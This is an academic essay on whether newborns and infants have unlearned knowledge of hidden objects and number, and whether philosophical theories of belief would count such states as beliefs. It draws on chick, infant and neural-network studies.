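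In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) tested whether chicks can expect an object to be absent. A chick that searches elsewhere for a missing ball might only expect the ball to be somewhere else, so the team watched how 8-day-old chicks looked at events in which an object was unexpectedly missing or unexpectedly present. The chicks reacted differently to the two. When an object unexpectedly appeared, they tended to look with the left eye, a known sign that a bird is responding to something new, although this tendency depended on the chick's sex.

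Some of this evidence is stronger than looking times, because a chick that walks behind a screen to reach its ball is using information about a hidden object to get something it wants. But an eight-day-old chick has had plenty of time to learn, and if it has lived with an object for several days, it may have seen that object disappear behind a food dish. The results are most convincing when the chick could not have seen one thing pass behind another in its cage.

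Findings from chicks also may not apply to babies. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object to drawing conclusions about humans from other animals. They point out that a bird's wing and a human arm share an evolutionary origin, but their bones differ in important ways. Versace and Vallortigara have some evidence in favour of the comparison, since chicks and human newborns both show early preferences for face-like patterns, dots that move like the joints of a walking animal, and objects that start moving by themselves.

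These parallels make a common inheritance plausible, but they concern what attracts attention, not what either species expects of hidden objects. The chicks do show that a vertebrate brain can come to treat hidden objects as still there after very little visual experience, so it is unreasonable to assume that babies must need months of that experience.

### Learning before birth

In a commentary on Spelke's book, the psychologist Vincent Reid objects that learning starts well before birth. Newborns prefer their mother's voice, and the melody of their cries reflects the language they heard in the womb. Fetuses also move their eyes to follow a light on the mother's abdomen. Spelke replies that learning from light in the womb can play only a limited role, because rats and chicks kept in darkness before and after birth perceive the world at least as well as newborn babies do.

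This seems a good answer for vision, but darkness doesn't stop an animal from hearing or touching. In the best-known example, the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that newly hatched ducklings prefer the calls of their own species, even if they have never heard their mother. He then showed that this preference depends partly on the sounds the embryo itself makes in the egg. Ducklings he had muted before hatching were less able to tell their species' call from others. A researcher who had isolated ordinary ducklings only from their mothers would have missed this, and could have taken the preference for unlearned knowledge.

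Darkness does not stop all activity in the visual system. Before the eyes start to work, cells in the retina fire in waves that send signals to the brain. In 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues recorded these waves in young mice that had not yet opened their eyes. For a short period, the waves tended to move across the retina as the scene would when the mouse later ran forwards. When the researchers disrupted this pattern, cells in the superior colliculus, a brain area that may also process motion in newborn babies, developed altered responses to the direction of movement.

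Animals on the visual cliff rely mainly on this kind of visual motion to judge depth. Spelke suggests that the waves might produce or sharpen depth perception before an animal has seen anything. So although rats reared in the dark had not learned about depth from the visible world, their brains may have been adjusting to signals from their own eyes.

### A network trained on retinal waves

In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used artificial networks to study how much a brain could gain from such signals. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on up to 160,000 images from a simulator of retinal waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks. These transformers divided each image into small squares but had no other built-in information about how images are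 organised.

For each image, the network computed a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusted the network's weights so that images from the same 300-millisecond window got similar embeddings and images from different times got dissimilar ones. No one told the network what any image contained. The researchers then froze the weights and looked for three features that neuroscientists have found in the visual systems of newborn animals:

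- Early layers of the network had become sensitive to edges, so that lines at similar angles had similar embeddings.
- Later layers had become sensitive to shape. They grouped unfamiliar objects by outline rather than by colour.
- Receptive fields grew from layer to layer. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it.

Untrained networks had none of these features. Networks trained on the same images in a scrambled order did not develop them either, which suggests that the smooth movement of the waves was essential.

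Pandey and colleagues go further than their results when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. They showed that realistic waves and a suitable learning rule are enough to produce the three features in a model. But the researchers supplied the waves and the rule themselves, while an animal's genes help to build the retina that produces the waves and the brain that learns from them. The results do support the narrower conclusion that when an animal has this kind of structure at birth, its genes need not have specified it directly.

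Applying this to expectations about hidden objects would be a much larger step. The shape test used whole objects in plain view, which a network can sort by outline without representing anything hidden. A visual system has to go beyond the two visible ends of a partly hidden rod to see it as one rod, and it has to keep track of a ball while it is absent from the image to expect it behind a screen. Retinal waves do not contain solid objects that pass behind others and reappear, so it is unclear how a visual system could learn either ability from them.

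A network that has adapted to smooth motion might still fill in some gaps. Researchers could show the trained network a rod moving behind a box and check whether its embedding is closer to that of a complete rod or of two short pieces. This would test only whether the network fills in partly visible objects. For a completely hidden ball, they would need a network with some form of memory, which could carry information from one image to the next.

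Even given the same facts about how the visual system developed, Spelke's and Ritchie's definitions classify edge sensitivity that came from retinal waves differently. It would be innate by Spelke's definition, because a wave in the retina is not an encounter with an edge or an object, but learned by Ritchie's, because the visual system extracted information from the waves.

### Does "it evolved" explain how it develops?

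Some critics think that calling a behaviour instinctive does harm. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked Lorenz's theory of instinct, which treated some patterns of behaviour as inherited. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* sets out the two most influential arguments. The first is that the label seems to explain the behaviour and so discourages people from studying how it develops. The second is that the label encourages bad inferences. A scientist who finds that a behaviour is universal in a species may assume that it will develop in any environment, which doesn't follow.

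Lehrman's examples included the pecking of newly hatched chicks. According to Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, Lehrman cited with approval the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo's theory that pecking develops from movements in the egg, where the embryo's heartbeat makes its head bob. Lorenz replied in 1965, conceding that no behaviour as a whole is innate, because every behaviour needs an environment in which to develop. But he thought that Kuo's theory made it a lucky accident that pecking gets the chick food. He argued that behaviour so well fitted to the world must reflect information about it, which an animal can get only through its own learning or the natural selection of its ancestors.

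Lorenz therefore wanted experiments to withhold only experience that could supply the specific information the behaviour reflects. The brown-headed cowbird, which grows up in the nests of other species, can sing roughly the right song without having heard it. The young bird has had many experiences, but none that could have taught it the song.

Lorenz and Kuo could both have been right about pecking. If head movements in the egg prepare chicks to peck, selection may have favoured embryos that developed this way. Lorenz allowed for something similar: an inherited mechanism that guides a young animal to learn what it needs, which he jokingly called an "innate schoolmarm".

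Senchuk uses an imaginary case to show how such a mechanism could mislead researchers. Red spots appear inside an eggshell when the temperature outside is right, and the embryo learns to peck at them. After hatching, the chick pecks at red seeds the first time it sees them. An experimenter who had kept it from seeing seeds until then would call the pecking innate, although the chick had learned it from the spots. Senchuk acknowledges that the example is far-fetched, but Gottlieb's ducklings show that the general problem is real.

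Moore and Lewkowicz make much the same objection to Spelke. They argue that all cognitive systems have a long evolutionary history, so having one does not set some systems apart from others. They also argue that selection acts on populations and does not explain how any individual developed. An isolation experiment, they add, can show only that the missing experience was probably not directly involved in developing the behaviour. They think researchers should treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until experiments have ruled it out.

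Spelke replies that this sets "an impossible standard". No experiment can remove every source of stimulation, because an animal's own heartbeat is one and the animal cannot live without it. A good experiment compares a hypothesis with the reasonable alternatives. She also thinks the standard is biased, because it presumes that experience is responsible unless someone proves otherwise. The bias would harm even those who think infants learn most of what they know, since they would have no reason to test their own claims.

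Spelke is right about the standard of proof, but her example of a beating heart is awkward because Kuo thought the heartbeat led to pecking. Researchers cannot always tell which alternatives are reasonable until they have studied how a behaviour develops, so Moore and Lewkowicz are right that a successful deprivation experiment should lead to further research on development. Their objection doesn't undermine the narrower claim that an animal did not learn something from the experience it lacked.

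Dhein argues that Lehrman's first argument applies to research on development, not to research on how an existing mechanism works. Whether a newborn's state is a belief depends largely on what the state now does. Its history matters more when someone appeals to evolution to say what the state is about, because they then need to show that selection, rather than learning, made the state fit the world.

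### What "unlearned" can mean for each behaviour

Calling a behaviour unlearned is informative only if we also say which experience the animal lacked, and that experience differs from one behaviour to another.

Newborns can root before they have ever fed, so they do not have to learn rooting from feeding. They might have learned part of it from touching their own faces in the womb, and no deprivation experiment on humans could rule this out.

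Babies who follow face-like patterns minutes after birth have not learned to do so by looking at real faces, and neither have chicks that have never seen a face. But Moore and Lewkowicz cite evidence that newborns do not distinguish human faces from those of other species. Newborns' unlearned preference is probably quite general, such as a preference for top-heavy patterns. Retinal waves before birth may have contributed to it.

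In the number experiment, the newborns who looked longer at arrays that matched a sequence of syllables had been hearing speech for months before birth, so they may have learned to keep track of amounts of sound. But they had been seeing for only a few days at most, so they had little chance to learn which sights go with which sounds. The connection between the two senses is therefore the part of this ability most likely to be unlearned, whether it connects numbers or only rough amounts.

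Rats can perceive depth without having seen a surface, and kittens come to avoid drops without learning that drops are dangerous. Some of human babies' depth perception is plausibly unlearned in this sense, but their fear of heights probably depends on experience of moving around.

Chicks need little visual experience to treat partly hidden objects as complete, and they may not need to have seen one object pass behind another. We can't yet say even this much about human newborns. The babies in the first two rod experiments averaged about two and three days old, respectively, and by then they had seen many things partly cover others, including their caregivers' hands and faces. If the positive results hold up, they will show that a few days of sight are enough for a baby to see a partly hidden rod as one object, but not that a baby could do so without any visual experience.

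## Is inborn knowledge of objects and number a kind of belief?

Suppose an infant watches a ball roll behind a screen. When someone lifts the screen, the ball is gone, and the infant looks longer than it would have if the ball had been there. The infant seems to have expected a ball it could not see. That expectation could be part of how the infant perceives the world, a belief about the ball, or something in between.

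*Revising Core Beliefs in Young Children* (Liu and Xu, 2021) cites experiments that found such expectations in infants aged two and a half to six months. Most of the evidence about fully hidden objects therefore comes from infants past the newborn stage. It is still relevant to newborns because Spelke argues that the systems behind these expectations are present at birth and work the same way throughout life.

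### Between perception and belief

Spelke calls these systems core knowledge. She thinks there are at least six, which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Like perception, they work from birth and operate automatically and unconsciously when we attend to the right kind of thing. Like beliefs, they also support action and inference about things we cannot perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object we have never touched.

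In 1988 Spelke thought that infants understand objects through a system like adults' explicit reasoning. She changed her mind when Brian Scholl and others showed that adults have the same object system as infants. Adults use this system unconsciously, and it has limits of attention and memory that their conscious reasoning about objects does not.

She now favours a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the object system resembles a physics engine, the software that computes how things move in a video game. If a ball is at position x with velocity v, the engine puts it at x + vΔt after a short time Δt, checks for collisions, and repeats the calculation. The calculation continues while a screen hides the ball from the infant, so a ball rolling at 20 centimetres a second behind a screen 40 centimetres wide should reappear after two seconds.

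If the ball does not reappear, the system can use Bayes' rule to infer why. The probability of an explanation h, given what the infant saw, d, is proportional to P(d | h) × P(h). The ball's failure to reappear is very likely if there is a wall behind the screen and unlikely if the space is empty. Unless hidden walls are extremely rare, the system should infer that something stopped the ball.

Spelke gives three reasons for separating core knowledge from both perception and belief. The best supported is that core knowledge stays constant, while perception and belief change with experience. Chess masters, for example, see relationships on a board that novices miss. By contrast, infants and adults show the same pattern of brain activity when they look at dots. For one to three dots, the response grows with each extra dot, as if people were attending to each dot individually. For 8 to 24 dots,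 the response does not grow with the number, but the brain still responds when the number changes, as if people were treating the dots as a group of a certain size.

However, the number system becomes more precise. Newborns can match sounds to pictures when the numbers differ by a factor of three, six-month-olds can distinguish numbers that differ by a factor of two, and mathematics lessons sharpen the ability further. Spelke leaves open whether the imprecision lies in the core system or in the perception and memory that work with it. This position is reasonable, but it makes her claim hard to test, because she could attribute any improvement to perception or memory.

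Brain recordings might help. In 2023 Giulia Gennari and colleagues played sequences of 4 or 12 tones to 3-month-olds who were resting or asleep. They trained a program to identify which number the infants had heard from their brain activity, and it also worked on recordings made while the infants were awake and looking at pictures. Spelke suggests playing five or six tones to find out whether the core system is exact. Gennari's result suggests that registering a number is different from believing something about it, since a sleeping infant probably isn't forming beliefs about how many tones there were.

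Spelke also argues that core knowledge is wholly unconscious, whereas perception and belief give rise to conscious experience. In some experiments, adults watched someone hide an object in a room and then became disoriented. When the room had no landmarks, many said they had guessed which corner to search, but they searched only the corners that fitted the room's shape. Yet core knowledge may not be entirely cut off from conscious thought. In experiments by Yi Lin and Moira Dillon, people saw two connected lines. They joined the free ends if told the lines were an incomplete object, but continued the pattern if told they were an incomplete path. Spelke accepts that the words activated core knowledge, though perhaps only through people's explicit concepts.

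The weakest of her three reasons is that core knowledge probably depends on structures beneath the cortex, while changeable beliefs depend on the cortex. She knows of no study that has imaged these structures in infants or chicks during the relevant tasks, and the region that responds to number in infants and adults is in the parietal cortex. Activity might start beneath the cortex and spread to that region, as she proposes, but we could not tell from its location whether it played the role of a belief.

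### Is core knowledge just perception?

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks there are only two kinds of system, perceptual and conceptual, and that core knowledge is perceptual. Her argument concerns the format of representations. Perceptual ones are iconic, like maps, whose parts stand for parts of the landscape and mirror their arrangement, while conceptual ones are more like sentences. The philosopher Ned Block draws a similar line in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2022).

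Carey holds that the infant has something like a moving map, on which a mark for the ball continues behind a mark for the screen. A map can show where the ball is, but it has no symbol for "not" or "if". The infant could therefore represent the ball as being behind the screen without being able to think that if the ball is not there, it must be in the box.

Gauker objected to an earlier version of Carey's view in *Concepts are not icons* (2011). Carey holds that core knowledge includes the concepts of object and agency, and Gauker points out that we use these in thought as predicates, to classify things. A picture of a ball shows its shape and position, but no part of the picture stands for its being an object.

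Spelke replies that even perception is probably not purely iconic. Vision may work like the software behind an animated film, which generates images from a program written in a kind of language. The visual system would look for the scene most likely to have produced the image that reaches the eye. If core knowledge works similarly, it combines iconic and language-like formats.

This reply does not fully answer Carey, because a program that draws pictures does not give the pictures a way to express "not". Testing whether infants can represent that something is absent would be more informative. The chicks did react differently to unexpected absence and unexpected presence, but they might only have compared a picture of what they expected with what they saw.

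Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, draws on similarities between infants and adults to suggest that core knowledge of objects may be the same as mid-level vision, the processes that divide a scene into objects and keep track of them. An infant would then expect a ball to persist because of how it sees the ball, not because it has a theory about balls.

Several findings fit this well. If someone breaks a cracker in two, infants lose track of how much cracker there is, and adults also have trouble visually tracking an object that splits. When an object goes into a container, infants tend to remember its width, which determines whether it fits. Adults who watch similar scenes notice changes that affect whether the object will fit better than they notice other changes, but they don't show this advantage when the object merely passes behind something. Early studies of infants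 also led psychologists to test how adults track objects that split, and the adult results then inspired the cracker experiment.

Spelke argued that core knowledge outlasts momentary perception. Scholl answers that adults' visual records of objects can survive interruptions of at least eight seconds, which would be long enough for the ball to pass behind the screen. But he acknowledges some mismatches between core knowledge and vision. Infants seem to respond to one character helping another, and nobody has shown that vision represents helping. The way people talk about objects can also affect how infants track them, while mid-level vision seems largely unaffected by language.

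Spelke replies that people need lasting representations of places they cannot see to find their way, and of relationships to understand other people. Both tasks involve the hippocampus, which scientists usually associate with memory and planning. This is a good reason to doubt that all core knowledge is perceptual, but it does not show that the object system is separate from vision. Scholl's proposal is at least as plausible as Spelke's for the ball. It is less plausible for number, because newborns relate the number of sounds they hear to the number of things they see, which vision alone could not do.

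### Might infants start with more?

In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) agree with Spelke that infants have innate abstract representations in all six areas. They think infants probably have many other unlearned resources, including exact representations of one, two and three and a way to represent possibilities. An infant with these resources might be able to consider whether the ball had stopped behind the screen or fallen down a hole, which would bring its state closer to an adult's belief.

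Spelke agrees that the ability to represent possibilities may be innate, but she thinks it builds on core knowledge. For example, when a rat meets an unexpected barrier, it pauses, and brain cells that represent particular places fire in the order the rat would pass those places on different routes it could take. The background brain activity differs from that of a walking rat, which may stop the animal from remembering routes it only considered. Spelke also worries that a large stock of innate concepts would give children too many combinations to search through as they learn. Margolis and Laurence answer that adults have many more concepts than infants and can still learn.

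Margolis and Laurence also explain why it is controversial whether core knowledge contains concepts at all. For the philosopher Gareth Evans, a representation is a concept only if it can combine freely with all the thinker's other concepts. John McDowell ties concepts to conscious, rational reflection. Core knowledge fails both tests, because its systems work separately and automatically. On Jerry Fodor's account, however, its representations would arguably be concepts. Margolis and Laurence say that nativists don't need to settle this, since their claim is about what children start with, whatever we call it. But the question matters for belief, because if an infant needs concepts to believe that the ball is behind the screen, and Evans is right about concepts, its core knowledge of the ball is not a belief.

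### States that guide behaviour without being beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, illustrates his category with an experiment by Béla Julesz. People saw a random pattern of dots with one eye and, with the other, a copy in which a section had been shifted sideways. The section appeared to float in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but they were aware only of the depth.

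Stich thinks beliefs differ from such states in two ways. Normal adults can usually become aware of what they believe, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any conclusion. Suppose someone had told the viewers they would win a prize if the dots were shifted. A viewer who believed the dots were shifted could conclude that they had won, but the state in the visual system would not lead to that conclusion.

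The philosopher Gilbert Harman held a broader view of belief. He argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onwards, and that we believe whatever we use as a premise. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. Stich seems right. If only beliefs could take part in inference, a physics engine in the infant's brain would produce beliefs just by calculating where the ball should be, even if the infant could do nothing else with the result.

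Stich's two marks may not always go together. Another essay called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* describes someone who would consciously judge that a principle of grammar is true, and who believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but who is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Infants cannot report what they are aware of, so in practice we can test only the second mark. If the infant's state is subdoxastic, it might affect where the infant looks without combining with much else that the infant knows.

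Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes a different kind of state, named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks to it. The call both describes a fact, that there is food here, and directs the chicks to come and eat. It leads directly to action, without the chicks first forming a belief about the food and then consulting their desire to eat. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, Millikan regards states that describe and direct at once as the most primitive kind of mental representation, and thinks that humans share them with other animals.

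The infant's state could both represent the ball as behind the screen and direct the infant's eyes there. Having a mental map would not be enough to make this state a belief. Millikan says that if a bee uses a mark for nectar on its inner map only to fly to the nectar, the mark still both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee there. A purely descriptive state, such as a belief, must combine with a separate goal to guide action. Millikan suggests that newborns who copy an adult's facial movements may use a state that both depicts the adult's movement and directs their own, but the evidence for such copying is too uncertain to support this.

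In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" for a state in which a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act are linked by association. In one of her examples, a visitor on the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believes the glass is safe but has an alief that links the sight of the drop with fear and an urge to get off. Gendler argues that this state is not a belief because it does not change with the evidence. The kittens that came to avoid the deep side of the visual cliff, even though the glass had always held them, may have been in a similar state.

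An alief about the ball would link the sight of it disappearing to a feeling of expectancy and a readiness to look. But we can recognise the visitor's fear as an alief because it conflicts with what the visitor believes, and a young infant may have no conflicting belief. There is also an objection to using Gendler's and Stich's tests to decide what counts as a belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words and the states that show only in their behaviour both meet these tests imperfectly, so both are equally good candidates for belief. On this view, an infant's occasional failures would not rule out belief, and we need to look at how much the infant can do.

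### What would an infant do with a belief about the ball?

If the infant believed that the ball was behind the screen, it could use that belief for different purposes. Some evidence suggests that infants use information about unseen objects for more than looking. In 1991 Rachel Clifton and colleagues tested infants about six months old with large and small objects that made different sounds. When the infants heard the objects in the dark, they reached differently for the large one and the small one. They used what they had learned about an object they could no longer see to prepare their hands for it.

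By about a year, infants also investigate surprising events. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson found that infants who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen one apparently float tended to drop it. A state that only directed the infants' eyes to the toy would not explain why they chose a test suited to what they had seen.

However, much older children can fail to use what infants seem to know. In 2000 Neil Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball down a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A wall stopped the ball behind one of the doors, and the top of the wall was visible above the screen. Children aged two and two and a half opened the right door no more often than chance, but three-year-olds did better. The younger children may have found it hard to work out which door the wall was next to. Noticing that an outcome is wrong may also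 be easier than predicting the right one. But these results should make us cautious about treating an infant's longer look as a sign of a belief that the infant could use in other ways.

The best test of Millikan's category would give children a reason to avoid the hidden object, which none of these experiments did. Experimenters could teach infants that one ball plays music and another makes an unpleasant noise, and then roll each behind a screen. If infants moved towards the screen for the musical ball and away from it for the unpleasant one, they would be combining the ball's location with different goals.

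A belief should also combine with other information. In an experiment that Spelke describes, Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed 10-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that came out from opposite sides of a screen, one at a time. When the screen was lifted, the infants showed no sign of expecting two objects. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different, because they looked longer during these events than when the objects were two identical shoes. But in another study, infants did expect two objects when each appeared from behind its own screen, with a visible gap between the screens. Infants seem to have counted the objects by how they moved through space, not by how they looked. Carruthers explains this by supposing that the infant's physics engine tracks objects without using information about what kind of thing they are, and that infants only later combine its results with their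 knowledge of kinds.

Words can help infants do this sooner. In 2002 Xu found that 9-month-olds expected two toys behind a screen if they had heard a different word for each one. Scholl considers such findings a problem for his own view, since vision should not depend on what people say. Xu's finding is also a problem for the view that the state is subdoxastic, because the infants seem to have combined information about a hidden object with information from a different source, speech.

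Infants also do more with number than tell two quantities apart. If ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, infants in the second half of their first year look longer when the screen rises to reveal ten than when it reveals five. In 2008 Xu and Vashti Garcia showed 8-month-olds a box of mostly white balls. The infants looked longer when a person who could not see into the box drew out mostly red ones. To find this surprising, they had to relate the proportions in the box to the sample. By eight to ten months, infants' knowledge of objects and number has some of the integration that Stich requires, but their failure to use an object's appearance shows how incomplete that integration is. Newborns who match sounds to pictures by number have shown much less integration.

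Finally, the infant should be able to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. Liu and Xu tested this over video calls with 24 children between four and six years old. Some saw four events in which an object went behind one of two screens and then turned up behind the other, without crossing the gap between them. The rest saw the object stay behind the first screen. Both groups then predicted where new objects would be.

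| What the children predicted | After events that broke the principle | After ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| An object will turn up behind the other screen | 81% | 10% |
| An object will pass through a solid wall | 69% | 30% |
| An object will work a toy without touching it | 50% | 27% |

The difference in the last row fell just short of significance. The children applied what they had seen to new situations, with doors in place of the screens, as readily as to ones like the original. They also changed two of three expectations about what agents want and do. They did not change the third, that agents take the shortest path to a goal, but even children who had seen only ordinary events predicted a needless jump 65% of the time.

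Spelke reports that Liu and Xu now regard core knowledge of agents and social beings as more like belief, and core knowledge of objects and number as more like perception because it is harder to revise. Their 2021 results do not fit this division neatly, since the largest change concerned objects. The dissertation *Children Revise Their Core Beliefs About Objects, Agents, and Social Groups* raises the possibility that humans can revise more than other animals, since human adults can override the assumption that light comes from above and chickens cannot. If so, an animal's failure to revise an assumption would be weak evidence that infants could not revise it.

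Spelke replies that the children changed their explicit beliefs while their core knowledge stayed the same. Mathematicians learn to think about spaces with many dimensions, but they still use the same core systems as everyone else. The children also may not have changed their beliefs about real objects. They were watching animated slides, and might have concluded only that things jump between screens in this game.

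Researchers could test Spelke's reply by recording how long the children look as well as what they say. If a child predicts that the ball will be behind the other screen but still looks longer when it turns up there, the child has a belief that conflicts with its core knowledge, like the visitor on the glass walkway. If the child makes the same prediction and doesn't look longer, the core knowledge itself may have changed.

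The only earlier test of this kind that Liu and Xu knew of also used preschool children. A version for infants would have to allow for habituation. Experimenters could show infants several balls that turn up behind the wrong screen, then test them with a new object and new screens. Infants who had revised their expectation should look longer when the object is where it ought to be.

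## What do theories of belief say about a newborn?

The infants who seem to keep track of hidden balls are months old. For babies in their first days, the best-established finding is only that they turn to follow patterns that look like faces. Whether a newborn who follows a face believes that a face is there depends partly on what the baby can do and partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers think a belief is a representation stored in the mind. Others think it is a pattern in what someone does, feels and thinks, and still others think it is whatever we have to ascribe to someone to make sense of their behaviour.

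### Belief as a stored representation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind today accept the core of representationalism. On this view, believing that there is a face ahead means having a mental representation with that content and using it in the right way. Jerry Fodor thought these representations are sentences in a language of thought, an innate code that all humans share. A sentence in the brain counts as a belief only if the thinker can call it up when it is relevant, reason from it, and rely on it in deciding how to get what they want.

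Fodor posits an inner language mainly because thoughts have parts we can rearrange. Anyone who can think that the dog is chasing the cat can normally also think that the cat is chasing the dog. Other representationalists reply that maps have this property too, since a map that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. A creature could have either kind of representation without being able to speak, so representationalism is compatible with babies having beliefs.

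It does not follow that newborns have any beliefs. If they have a face template, it may well be a representation, but its only known effect is to steer the baby's gaze. One might argue that the baby already has the belief and lacks only the attention, memory and muscles to use it, but Rakoczy has a good reply to arguments of this kind. Suppose human pain consists in the firing of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres. If someone removed the fibres and made them fire in a test tube, nobody would be in pain, because the firing amounts to pain only when the fibres have their usual connections to everything else. Similarly, a newborn could have the same representation that an adult uses in believing that a face is there, and still not believe it, because the representation's connections to reasoning and action have not formed yet.

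On some representationalist theories, belief is easier to acquire. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe the Spinozan theory, on which people automatically believe any proposition they encounter and need attention and working memory to reject it. If so, a baby who could entertain the thought that a face was there would believe it at once, and its limited attention would only stop it from rejecting the thought. But the baby would still have to be able to entertain the thought, and having a template that steers its eyes doesn't show that it can.

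A standard objection to representationalism is that people believe far more than they could store. You believe that the solar system has fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on. Representationalists usually answer that you store only the belief that it has eight and can quickly derive the others, which you believe implicitly.

This answer is less helpful for the general assumptions that nativists ascribe to babies, such as that things still exist when they are out of sight. A baby's visual system could keep a record of each hidden object without containing any representation of the general principle, just as a chess program can tend to bring its queen out early although its code contains no rule for doing so. Such a baby would have no stored belief from which it could derive the principle. Representationalists would then seem to have to either deny that the baby believes the principle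 or say that acting as if it were true is enough for belief, which would mean giving up their theory. They could consistently say that a baby believes this ball is behind the screen but has no belief about objects in general.

Representationalists would change their conclusion about faces only if researchers found that newborns use the same information for a second purpose, such as working out where a voice will come from.

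### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, defends a different view, dispositionalism. On this view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to go to the fridge when you want a beer, to say yes if someone asks whether there is any, to feel surprised if you find none, and so on. It doesn't matter what mechanism produces these dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what is going on inside his head.

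Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait. People can match the profile of a belief to a greater or lesser degree, just as they can be more or less extraverted. For example, he gradually forgot the surname of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it, later he could only pick it out from similar names, and eventually he couldn't do even that. He thinks there was no precise moment when the belief disappeared.

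Children pass through stages between lacking a belief and having it. In *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, Schwitzgebel (1999) complains that research on object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, largely ignores these stages. He later argued that psychologists who think knowledge comes early tend to dismiss hard tests, while those who think it comes late tend to dismiss easy ones. If belief develops gradually, equally good tests should give different ages for when children acquire it. It would then not be contradictory that young infants look longer when a ball is missing, while two-year-olds open the wrong door to find one.

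A newborn who follows a face has only a small part of the profile of someone who believes that a face is there. It would be a stretch to call this even a borderline case of belief, just as we wouldn't call someone slightly extraverted because they once spoke to a stranger on a train.

People who have just become paralysed keep their beliefs, although they can no longer act on them. Newborns might likewise have beliefs that they can't act on. On Schwitzgebel's account, the paralysed person can still have beliefs because the relevant dispositions include feeling surprised and drawing conclusions. But we have grounds for assuming that this person has those inner dispositions, because they could reason before the paralysis. We have no such grounds for a newborn. Brain recordings might provide some. If a newborn's brain responded to a voice coming from somewhere other than the face as it does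 to other unexpected events, this would add to the baby's dispositional profile without requiring it to move.

The representationalists Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that dispositionalism is superficial because it describes how believers behave, whereas a stored representation would explain why. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody would insist that extraverts have an internal switch set to "E" just because that would give extraversion a neat cause. Something in the brain explains the behaviour, but it need not be one item for each belief. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) are not persuaded that Schwitzgebel has improved on older versions of dispositionalism by adding feelings and thoughts to the profile or by allowing partial matches.

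Schwitzgebel's reply seems adequate for newborns. Psychologists want to know whether a face template or a bias towards top-heavy patterns makes a baby turn its head, but they can investigate that without deciding whether to call any part of the mechanism a belief.

### Belief as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett starts from how we predict behaviour. We can use physics alone to predict how fast a bottle of milk will cool, which he calls taking the physical stance. When we take the design stance, we predict that a baby's heart will beat faster when the baby cries, because we know what hearts are for and assume that this one works properly. When we take the intentional stance, we predict that the baby's father will go to the kitchen because he wants the milk and believes it is there, and we assume that he will act rationally given his beliefs and desires.

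For Dennett, a creature has beliefs if its behaviour is complex and hard to predict from the physical and design stances, but fits a pattern that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and accurately. A newborn's face-following does not meet this condition. If we know that newborns turn towards top-heavy patterns, we can predict what the baby will do, and adding that it believes a face is there improves the prediction very little.

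A simple rule could also describe the newborns who look longer at arrays that match the number of sounds they hear, and some simple rule will fit almost any single result. The intentional stance becomes useful when ascribing one belief predicts many kinds of behaviour that would otherwise each need their own rule. So Dennett's verdict would change if ascribing the belief also predicted how the baby reacted to voices and to cardboard faces.

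Dennett also accepts that two conflicting interpretations can sometimes work equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. We might say the newborn believes there is a face and wants to see faces, or that it believes there are three blobs and wants to see blobs. Looking times don't favour either. A representationalist would conclude that we need better evidence about what the template stands for, whereas Dennett could say there is nothing more to find out.

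Dennett compares beliefs to the equator, which answers critics who may feel that this view makes beliefs unreal. There is no physical line across the Congo, but it is still true that the country lies on the equator. In the same way, ascribing a belief to someone can tell us something true about their behaviour even if no single thing in their brain is that belief. This is a fair answer, but it means that a newborn's belief could be no more real than the pattern in its behaviour, and for faces that pattern is very limited.

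### Davidson's argument from error

Donald Davidson also thought that believers are creatures whose behaviour we can interpret, but he denied that any creature without language qualifies. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument as follows:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes, such as hopes, fears or desires, has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
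3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. Therefore, a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

If the argument is sound, a newborn doesn't believe that milk is near or even want milk, at least in the sense in which an adult wants something. Davidson defended the second premise by arguing that a believer must grasp the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be. This is almost the opposite of the Spinozan theory, on which a baby could believe things without being able to doubt any of them. Davidson defended the third premise by arguing that we grasp this difference by communicating with someone else about an object we both respond to, which he called triangulation.

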